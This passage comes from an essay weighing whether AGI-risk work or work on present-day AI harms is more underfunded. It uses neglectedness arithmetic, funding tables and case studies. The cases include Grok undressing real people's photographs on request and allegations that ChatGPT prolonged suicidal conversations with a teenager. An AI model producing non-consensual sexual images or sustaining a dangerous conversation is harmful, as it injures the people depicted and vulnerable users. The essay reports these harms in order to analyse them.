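| A's budget times ten | $1,000m and $20m | 0.01 | 0.15 | $785m and $235m |
| B's budget times ten | $100m and $200m | 0.10 | 0.015 | $231m and $69m |

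When A has ten times the budget, it is still the more important area, but the next $1m does fifteen times as much good in B. If B's budget grows instead, A is underfunded. The test therefore doesn't favour either side of the dispute. If Hanna's field is A in the first row, she should consider joining Joseph, and if B then becomes popular and well funded, he should consider joining her. Someone who thinks present-day harms matter more, or that work on them achieves more, can run the same test with those harms as area A.

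These answers are exact only because the weights are invented. 80,000 Hours converts its ratios into scores, with two points for each factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or less, about a factor of 30, as a close call. Even the fifteenfold gap in the second row would be a close call if the weights were real estimates.

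The comparison also depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But in 2021 it used a curve that falls more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, multiplying the budget by ten divides the marginal value by about 2.4 instead of ten. If A followed it, the second row would show about 0.04 for A instead of 0.01, and B would be ahead by a factor of less than four.

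### Young fields and all-or-nothing problems

On the logarithmic curve, the first dollar does the most good, but people starting a new field often spend their first money on things that help nobody directly. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) describes finding problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of fish used as bait and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He first saw this neglect as an advantage, then realised that anyone who took up such a cause would have to learn everything from scratch. Joseph's field might need $5m for lawyers to win access to case files before the first audit could begin. At a budget of $1m, the shortcut would give area B a marginal value of 3 per $1m, twenty times its present figure, even though another $1m would not correct any decisions.

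Donny Feng argues that returns often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Besides set-up costs, he mentions learning from experience and network effects, such as a safety standard becoming more useful as more countries adopt it. His main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386bn in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and Feng thinks its fast growth is just starting. This is good evidence that a crowded field can still have plenty left to do. But solar companies can already raise money from investors who expect a profit, so it is weaker evidence that one more donation would do more good in solar than in geothermal energy, the less crowded alternative he mentions.

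In ordinary markets, a firm with increasing returns can undercut its rivals and grow until its returns start to diminish. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charities have no equally reliable way to do this, since donors may not notice that a larger organisation would do more good per dollar. 80,000 Hours answers that diminishing returns are still the norm across whole problems, and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation.

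The size of a field is also a poor guide to the value of joining it when a partial solution is worth little. *Against neglectedness* gives the examples of eliminating an infectious disease and getting the design of a safe AI exactly right. If Hanna's field needs a hundred research results and ninety-nine protect nobody, then the hundredth is no more valuable than the first, and every worker contributes equally to the outcome. But this argument assumes that the field will finish and that the amount of work is fixed. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits should often still grow roughly logarithmically. If the solution might take $10m or $10bn, each doubling of the budget has a similar chance of being the one that succeeds. Hanna doesn't know how hard her problem is, so his argument probably fits her case better.

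Political campaigns are another possible exception. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) argues that campaigns gain momentum as they grow, because each new supporter attracts allies and makes the cause harder for politicians to ignore. The post cites the abolition of slavery, which a broad coalition won against powerful economic interests. A reply to the post makes the fair objection that people have limited time and money, so someone who wants to join a popular cause needs a specific reason to think their support will speed it up. One such reason would be that a bill is three votes short of passing.

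All these examples are compatible with the formula. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) shows that the three ratios are an application of the chain rule from calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape. So increasing returns are a problem for the shortcut *a* ÷ *R*, but not for the formula. *Against neglectedness* had already used the same algebra to argue that the formula is just a longer way of writing "good done per extra unit", because everything in the middle cancels. Both points are right, so the formula can't be wrong, but it is only worth using when someone can estimate the three parts more reliably than the whole. It also breaks down for a problem with no budget, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1m already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

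### Small budgets with good reasons behind them

Some problems get little money because money wouldn't solve them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes work on preventing its causes, partly because many scientists think this is very hard. If they are right, the small budget is at least partly sensible. *Neglectedness is not enough* concludes that neglect is a good sign only when its cause is unrelated to how relevant or tractable the problem is.

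*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* extends this argument to a case where all other funders share Hanna's values, are well informed and move their money to wherever it does the most good. They would do so until the next dollar did equal good in every area they fund. Hanna could then learn nothing about an area's marginal value from its small budget, and the areas with no money at all would be the worst places to give.

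Real funders are less careful than that, but they may still know something relevant. In the worked example, a funder who thought B's weight was 2 instead of 3 would get 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, the same as for A, and would leave both budgets alone. Anyone who claims that B is underfunded therefore has to explain why 3 is a better estimate than the 2 implied by the existing budgets.

80,000 Hours partly agrees. It says neglectedness is a good proxy only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but adds that bad reasons are common because society is far from efficient at doing good. The critical post suggests looking directly for one bad reason, which is that other people place less value on those who would benefit. A funder who cares more about those people than others do can expect to find good opportunities others have left. 80,000 Hours makes this argument about future generations, and Joseph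 could make it about welfare claimants.

### What to count

How broadly a field is defined can change whether it looks underfunded. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it. Joseph could make almost any problem look neglected by narrowing it enough, for instance to wrongful welfare decisions in a single town. Importance and spending have to be measured for the same field. If Hanna counts the deaths from every possible AI catastrophe, she can't count only the money spent on research into human supervision.

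Money spent for other reasons can also help. Area B's $20m might leave out $40m of ordinary legal aid that helps the same families appeal. If that money is just as effective, the field has $60m, and the marginal value falls from 0.15 to 0.05, half of A's. Hanna's field has the same difficulty, because some of what AI companies spend on making their products obey instructions may also reduce AGI risk. 80,000 Hours usually counts only work done specifically on the problem, then lowers its estimate of tractability to allow for the rest. Someone could instead count everything, weighted by how useful it is. Either method works if applied to both areas.

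Expected funding is harder to count than money already received. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Anton Leicht predicted that many employees of the leading AI companies would soon become very rich as their employers went public, and that some would spend heavily on AI safety policy. A donor who counts this money as already available may abandon a field that can't pay its staff this year, but someone planning a thirty-year career can't ignore it. If A's budget is about to rise from $100m to $1bn, a dollar given after the rise will do a tenth as much good on the logarithmic curve as one given now.

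That assumes the field can spend the money well, which Leicht doubts in American AI politics. He describes a handful of advocacy organisations, most committed to similar tactics, and argues that new ones need experienced staff, a reputation and time to test their messages. He also fears that concentrated spending provokes opponents to spend as well. His example is a congressional primary in New York, where a candidate who campaigned on AI safety lost despite $19m spent in his support. He advises established funders to start building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives. If he is right, the expected money reduces the value of another donor and increases the value of someone who can run a good organisation.

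Feng makes a similar distinction between money and skill. An area may have plenty of funding but too few qualified people, and he mentions AI safety as a possible case. One of the comments below *Against neglectedness* suggests a simple model:

effective resources = √(funding × talent)

Suppose area A has $100m and 400 skilled workers. Its effective resources are √(100 × 400) = 200, and each extra worker adds about 0.25. If funding quadruples to $400m and nobody new joins, effective resources rise to 400 and each extra worker adds about 0.5, twice as much as before, because there is more money per worker.

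But on the logarithmic curve, each unit of effective resources now does half as much good, because the field has twice as many. The two effects cancel out for someone like Hanna, so an extra worker does as much good as before, but the value of a donor's next $1m has fallen to a quarter. A rich field can therefore be a poor place to give money and still a good place to work, so Hanna should give more weight to how many people can do her kind of work than to how much money her field has.

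### Why underfunding can last

An area can stay underfunded even when it offers more good per dollar than others, although we might expect someone to notice and fund it until the advantage disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, describe an example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person a year. At least eleven high-level panels have recommended improvements since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters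 reward governments for relief but not for preparedness.

The best-known evidence for this is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009), which compared US federal disaster spending with presidential election results by county from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but on average not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it before the next presidential election. They suggest several reasons why voters don't reward this spending. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while a flood barrier is a shared benefit that few notice. The barrier may not prevent any damage until the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody can see the damage it prevented.

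Voters may be less short-sighted than these results imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study, reports that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators typically think. If so, part of the reason the preparation doesn't happen is that legislators misjudge voters.

This could explain why Hanna's field might stay short of money for decades even if it deserved more. If she succeeds, no voter will thank anyone for the catastrophe that didn't happen. But the same explanation would fit a danger that didn't exist, because voters wouldn't pay to prepare for that either. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the $15 because floods and hurricanes happen often enough to leave records of the damage. Hanna has no such record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the argument about pandemics but reject extending it to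 human extinction from AI.

Relief doesn't simply follow need, so the urgent needs of the families Joseph writes about don't guarantee that his field does better. Healy and Malhotra cite research finding that political considerations accounted for nearly half of American federal disaster payments, and a study of India in which politicians responded more vigorously to crises where the media had a greater presence. If help depends on votes and media coverage, people with neither can expect less of it. When an algorithm cuts off benefits, each family gets its own letter and may not know that a computer was involved or that the same thing has happened to others. *Everything is neglected* suggests that groups at the margins of donors' concern tend to get the least. But for Joseph, as for Hanna, a group's lack of power doesn't show that more money would help it. He can look for evidence that it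 would by counting the decisions his audits overturn.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can get used to damage that is gradual and widespread. They are describing the slow decay of institutions, such as journalism losing readers to chatbots, but people could get used to wrongful decisions too. Joseph's most useful work may also be preventive. If he finds the fault before the welfare office starts using its algorithm, no family loses its payments and nobody has a reason to be grateful. A politician would get more credit for compensating the victims of a scandal than for preventing it.

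### A checklist

1. Name the two areas you are comparing, and draw their boundaries by the same rule. Use the same boundary for the size of the problem and for the resources.
2. Estimate how much good a 1% increase in resources would do in each area, then work out what percentage increase one more unit would be.
3. Find out why the budget is small. Look for a reason unrelated to the chance of success, such as beneficiaries who can't vote or pay, or results that come after the next election.
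4. Consider how far along the field is. If it still has to pay set-up costs, or needs a complete solution before anyone benefits, don't rely on *a* ÷ *R*.
5. Use the resources the field will probably have while you are working in it or giving to it, allowing for the chance that promised money never comes.
6. Ask people in the field what they would do with another $1m and with another skilled colleague. If they could use only one of them, compare areas by that one.
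7. Make your least certain estimate ten times larger, then ten times smaller. If either change reverses the answer, treat the comparison as a close call.

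## How much money and how many people each area has

Funding for AGI risk has grown quickly, and the old complaint that hardly anyone pays for this work is out of date. Foundations now give far more to work on AGI risk than to work on present-day harms. Public bodies and companies also spend money on present-day harms, but they rarely record it separately, so nobody can say with confidence which area has more in total.

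### People working on AGI risk

The usual headcount comes from Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the field several times. He estimated that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2025 he counted about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. He searched for organisations with Google and its Gemini research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

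This method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses the many people who do the work elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that many academics never use the label and that Chinese groups were missing. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical researchers, while McAleese had counted ten. The count is also too high in places. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list.

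The non-technical list also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute and 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work largely on AI already in use. Joseph could easily work at either, and McAleese would then count him in the same field as Hanna.

Company teams make up a small part of the total. McAleese lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. People working on present-day harms would be much harder to count, because a benefits lawyer or a data protection inspector may spend only one day a week on AI.

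### Money for AGI risk

In a 2023 review of AI safety funding, McAleese cited an estimate that the world spent about $9m on the field in 2017. His figures for the main philanthropic funds add up to about $117m for 2022. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $73m of that. Another $32m came from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November, so some of those grants may never have been paid.

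Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field, and expects to commit over $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Some of these commitments run for several years, so the money researchers can spend in 2026 is growing more slowly than the totals.

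The best overview of the other funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists eleven grantmakers as of August 2026. Its figures add up to about $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn expected for 2026, with Coefficient Giving providing more than half in both years. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another. The second-largest entry for 2026, $350m from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, is based on the assumption that the second half of its year will match the first.

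The third-largest entry is a guess that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, will give $250m to AI safety. The foundation granted only $7.6m in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It promised $25bn with no deadline in October 2025, and $1bn over the following year in March 2026. The $1bn covers health research and jobs as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the resilience programme will work on model safety, biological threats and making AI tools safer for young users. The work on young users addresses a present-day harm, so some of the $250m may belong to Joseph's side.

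Governments also fund some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models, had a budget of £66m in 2025/26, and the science ministry, DSIT, plans £60m a year from then until 2029/30. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced a further £120m ($161m) in October 2026, equal to two more years at the planned rate. The institute now has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the American equivalent's budget at $10m a year. Not all of this money is for AGI risk, since the British government justified its increase partly by citing AI-assisted hacking, which has already begun.

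AI companies seldom publish what their safety teams cost. McAleese estimated about $32m a year for four companies in 2023, with a range of $19m to $54m. He guessed the size of each team and multiplied it by twice the median salary, to allow for overheads. The companies are now much larger, so this figure is probably far too low for 2026.

### Money for present-day harms

Ten years ago, Joseph's field had richer donors than AI safety did. Observer reports that in 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10m towards a new fund for research on bias, accountability and public-interest AI. That was more than the estimated total spending on AI safety that year.

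In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they were "collectively contributing more than $200 million" to reduce AI harms and promote responsible use, according to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*. *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, published by Open Society Foundations, one of the ten, instead refers to $200 million that the foundations had already invested in the field. At least some of the money was therefore probably not new, and neither announcement gives the period it covers.

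In October 2025, ten foundations formed a coalition called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* puts the commitment at $500m over five years, an average of $100m a year. Six of the ten had also joined the 2023 pledge of $200m, so adding the two totals could count some programmes twice. Most of the money will stay with the individual foundations, which make their own grants on the shared themes, and the rest will go into a common pool.

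The first grants from the pool came in May 2026 and totalled $8m. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including Timnit Gebru's DAIR and the AI Now Institute, and $3m for a project to give communities a say over AI. The other $10m in the title was for an open call that launched in September (Humanity AI, 2026), so those applicants had not yet received any money. The grant to Resolution is twenty times the $8m, but this comparison understates the coalition's funding because most of its money never enters the pool.

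Humanity AI also covers much more than harm. Its five themes are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Security is the closest to Joseph's audits of welfare decisions, since it includes automated decisions about credit, but the open call covers only education, work and culture. So he could work in a field backed by a $500m coalition and still have no obvious place to apply for funding.

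The OpenAI Foundation's grants to community groups are even further from his work. *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50m for 163 American nonprofits to explore how AI can help them. Some may use it to help people claim benefits, but the grants are mostly for using AI well, so they count as funding for neither AGI risk nor present-day AI harms.

Public research money is similarly hard to divide. The British research funder UKRI has committed £1.6bn to AI over four years, some of it for explainable systems and for keeping people involved in decisions. That might help Joseph, Hanna, or a company that sells software to hospitals. HM Treasury has promised a smaller sum with a clearer purpose, £10m a year to study what AI will do to jobs (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

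Regulators and companies may well spend more on present-day harms than all these foundations do. Data protection authorities and equality bodies handle complaints about algorithms alongside their other work, and seldom publish a separate budget for AI. Technology companies employ trust-and-safety staff to remove abusive material and protect users. TikTok's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that the company had more than 40,000 such staff and expected to spend over $2bn on the work that year. Most of that money pays for ordinary moderation, but the work also includes dealing with sexual deepfakes. Even a tenth of TikTok's spending would be twice Humanity AI's yearly average.

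### Which figures are comparable

| Area and who pays | Amount | Period | Spent or pledged | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI risk: main philanthropic funds | $117m | 2022 | Granted, though FTX may not have paid everything | AI safety |
| AGI risk: eleven grantmakers | about $550m | 2025 | Granted or committed | AI safety, with some double counting |
| AGI risk: the same grantmakers | about $1.8bn | 2026 | Expected | As above, including several guesses |
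| AGI risk: UK AI Security Institute | £66m (about $89m) | 2025/26 | Budgeted | Testing and research, including hacking |
| AGI risk: UK AI Security Institute | £240m, plus £120m announced later | £240m covers 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | As above |
| AGI risk: US equivalent | $10m | Per year | Budgeted | Testing of models |
| AGI risk: four companies' safety teams | about $32m | 2023 | Estimated | Staff costs and overheads |
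| Present-day harms: ten foundations | over $200m | Announced November 2023 | Partly spent already | Harms and beneficial uses |
| Present-day harms: Humanity AI | $500m | Five years from October 2025 | Pledged | Five broad themes |
| Present-day harms: Humanity AI's pool | $8m, plus $10m reserved | 2026 | $8m awarded | Part of the $500m |
| Both areas: UKRI | £1.6bn | 2026 to 2030 | Committed | All AI research |
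| Present-day harms: regulators | No separate figure | | | |
| Present-day harms: TikTok's trust and safety | over $2bn | 2024 | Expected | All moderation |

Only the foundation rows are worth comparing across the two areas. Even these define spending on present-day harms generously, since Humanity AI's $100m a year includes work on culture and education that has little to do with harm. The British institute can be compared with its American counterpart, but a regulator that investigates AI among many other things is too different to compare with either. The UKRI and TikTok figures show how much money might be relevant, but give almost no indication of how much of it is.

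### The Anthropic money

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the listing price according to the Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75bn at the same price, into a public-benefit fund. Together these come to $187bn, about a hundred times what the eleven safety grantmakers expect to give in 2026.

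These sums are for all causes. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing to receive a share, and at least one founder intends to donate to an American savings scheme for children. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company has suggested its fund might help people whose jobs AI affects, and that its safety research will stay inside the company. If so, the fund could do more for people AI already harms than for Hanna's field.

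The money will also take time to arrive. Some of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also plan to give, but many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this projection covers all causes and depends on OpenAI listing its shares as well.

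The value of the pledges depends on Anthropic's share price. Earlier in 2026, when investors valued the company at $380bn, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8bn. Its value has since tripled, though no one has pledged more shares, and it could also fall. When FTX, an earlier wealthy funder of the field, collapsed, some charities had to return grants they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that he expects no repeat of that, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately. A fall in the share price would only reduce what they had left to give.

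AI safety funding already depended partly on how well AI companies did. Coefficient Giving's main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple have since moved that stake into a nonprofit. An advantage of this dependence is that money tends to be plentiful when AI is advancing fast and safety work is most needed. If a crash came because AI had stopped improving, Hanna's field would lose income just as its problem became less urgent. But share prices can also fall because interest rates rise, in which case the field would lose income even though the danger was no smaller.

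The greater worry is whether groups that review AI companies can stay independent of their funders. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, relies on Coefficient Giving, which recently recommended more than $70m for it over two years. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofit that might review the company. A reviewer who hopes for such a donation has a reason to be gentle. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is weak evidence of motive because her group went without funding, but the incentive would exist even if everyone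 involved were honest.

Coefficient Giving also funds some of the reporting and advice on this subject. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, and 80,000 Hours has long received much of its money from Coefficient Giving too. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected organisations would be. The shared funding doesn't make their figures wrong, and Transformer did print Elmore's accusation. The figures for the Ford and MacArthur pledges are also self-reported, since they come from the foundations' own announcements.

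### Whether either area is underfunded

The first item on the checklist for underfunding is how each field's boundaries are drawn, and here the answer depends on it. On the logarithmic curve, if Hanna's field has ten times the money, a 1% increase in funding must do ten times as much good there as in the other field for the next dollar to be worth the same in both. The last column of this table gives that multiple.

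| What is compared | AGI risk, per year | Present-day harms, per year | Multiple AGI risk needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, 2022–23 | $117m | $100m | 1.2 |
| Foundations, 2025 | $550m | $100m | 5.5 |
| Foundations, 2026 | $1.8bn | $100m | 18 |
| Foundations, 2026, plus part of the Anthropic pledges | $3.7bn | $290m | 13 |
| Foundations, 2026, plus governments and companies | $2.1bn | $3.1bn | 0.7 |

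The first row is based on the assumption that the $200m pledge of 2023 covered two years, and the second and third use Humanity AI's yearly average. The fourth is a hypothetical in which 10% of the $187bn goes to AGI risk and 1% to present-day harms over ten years. The last row adds invented amounts to both sides, $300m to Hanna's for institutes and company safety teams and $3bn to Joseph's for regulators and trust-and-safety staff.

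In 2022 or 2023, someone who thought AGI risk even slightly more important than present-day harms, and equally tractable, could reasonably say that foundations were underfunding it by comparison. To say the same in 2026, they would have to think that a 1% increase in funding for AGI risk did 18 times as much good as a 1% increase for present-day harms. Many of Hanna's colleagues do think so, because of the number of lives at stake. But 80,000 Hours' standard treats an 18-fold gap as a close call, so the budgets no longer clearly favor working on AGI risk, nor do they rule it out. If returns diminish as slowly as on the curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell in 2021, the required multiple falls from 18 to about three.

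Counting the Anthropic pledges could help Joseph more than Hanna in relative terms. In the fourth row, her field's income doubles, while his nearly triples with a tenth of the new money because his field is so much smaller. But he can't hire anyone with pledged money yet, and he would be unwise to turn down a grant this year because a billionaire might fund work on welfare algorithms next year.

The last row reverses the result, but it isn't much use to Joseph because it includes TikTok's moderators, who don't examine welfare offices' fraud algorithms. To judge whether his own work is underfunded, he should count only the money and people in independent audits of public decisions, and only the harm those audits address. The reason for a small budget also matters. Foundations may give little to such audits because welfare claimants have no influence over the foundations, which would be a bad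 reason. They may also think that a government that uses an algorithm on its poorest citizens should pay to have it checked, which is a fairly good reason if the government does pay.

For Hanna, the shortage of people matters more than the budget. By McAleese's figures, philanthropic funding per safety worker was about $290,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2025. If the workforce grew by a quarter in 2026, the grantmakers' planned spending would come to about $1.3m per worker. Some of these workers are paid by companies or governments, and research on large models needs expensive computers, so workers would not each have $1.3m to spend freely. Still, Coefficient Giving says that its growth is limited mainly by staff time and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It is recruiting, so it has an interest in saying this, but its spending is consistent with the claim.

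A donor with $1m and a researcher choosing a career could look at the same figures and choose different areas. Funding is easier to replace in Hanna's field than it was three years ago, but skilled colleagues may be as hard to find as ever. Hanna could work on controlling future AI and donate part of her salary to Joseph's office, where the money would go further. It is harder to tell whether Joseph also needs her labour. If his office has turned away good auditors for lack of funds, a donation would help it more than her labour would.

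People in both fields prefer to compare their funding with what companies spend on building AI. The funding round that valued Anthropic at $380bn raised $30bn, nearly 17 times what the eleven safety grantmakers expect to give in 2026 and 300 times Humanity AI's yearly average. But investors provide that money because they expect a profit, and neither Hanna nor Joseph can redirect it by changing jobs. The comparison is a good argument for making companies pay for more testing and for independent audits, but it gives Hanna no reason to prefer her own field to Joseph's, because both receive far less than $30bn.

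## What neglecting present-day harms costs

Comparing budgets leaves out the people who get hurt while a field is short of money or staff. Three well-documented cases illustrate what happens to them and help us judge whether one more person like Joseph would have prevented any of the harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For about fifteen years, until 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts their number in the tens of thousands. From 2013 the office used an algorithm to select cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses government documents and a regulator's investigation to reconstruct how the algorithm worked.

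The algorithm scored each application by how likely it was to contain mistakes, and adjusted itself as it processed more cases. It used citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. When it selected a family, the tax office suspended their payments and investigated them. Officials could not see what had produced the score. They asked parents for more evidence but refused to explain what was missing or wrong. An unsigned contract or a late payment was enough for the office to label a parent a fraudster and demand a large sum back at once. The office had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, so it had an incentive to accuse people whether or not they were guilty.

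DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. The article also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* gives a later count of at least 3,532. The scandal may not have caused all of these removals, but the investigators behind the later count gave it a central role.

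In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator concluded that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner" (AP, 2020), and it later fined the tax office €2.75m. But Amnesty stresses that the algorithm was only a small part of the scandal. The algorithm also cannot have selected anyone the office accused before 2013. A parliamentary inquiry put much of the blame on laws that treated small mistakes as fraud (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024).

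Almost anyone in the system could have caught the problem, and whistle-blowers, lawyers and the National Ombudsman did raise the alarm, but the authorities did not act. The inquiry found that the administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was and still failed to protect people. A good audit in 2013 might have got citizenship removed from the model, but the parents also needed someone who could make the tax office act on the warnings.

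### Sexual images of real people

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, contains many reports of sexual deepfakes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's editor, includes a 2025 entry about a man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of AI-generated pornography, and several 2026 entries about school pupils who reportedly made fake nude images of classmates.

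The largest episode began in late December 2025 on the social network X. Users gave Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, photographs of real people and asked it to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million such images, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the CCDH's estimate and a lower one from The New York Times, of at least 1.8 million images of women in nine days.

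Both figures are for images, not victims, and Grok could make many images of one person. The CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). It did not look at the original photographs or the users' instructions, or establish whether anyone had consented (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). The estimate for children comes from about a hundred images in the sample, so sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, though even 19,000 in eleven days is appalling.

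xAI's staff were best placed to prevent Grok from undressing people in photographs, and a tester with a few photographs could have found the problem in an afternoon. Musk reposted generated images of people in bikinis, so the company's leadership knew roughly what the feature did. X limited it to paying users on 8 and 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, after a public outcry, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act.

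### Chatbots and suicidal users

Most of what the public knows about the third case comes from allegations in a lawsuit and OpenAI's reply to them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, which accuses the company of negligence, defective design and failure to warn users. They allege that ChatGPT built a relationship with their son over many conversations, drew him away from people who could have supported him, and discussed suicide with him instead of ending the exchange. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but that the company had put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune (2025)).

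OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the court that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The two sides' accounts are compatible on some points, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still prolong a dangerous conversation. In February 2026 a San Francisco court began handling several similar suits together, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the plaintiffs.

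Nobody knows how many people chatbots have harmed in this way. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure counts the people in danger who talk to ChatGPT, not the people it harms, and ChatGPT's advice may have kept some of them alive.

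Controlled tests leave out much of the problem. McBain and colleagues (2025, *Psychiatric Services*) asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots handled the least and most dangerous questions much as clinicians would, but were inconsistent on those in between. The lawsuit concerns months of conversation rather than single questions, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Outsiders can test for this decline, but only OpenAI could see it happening to a particular user.

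### What the incident counts measure

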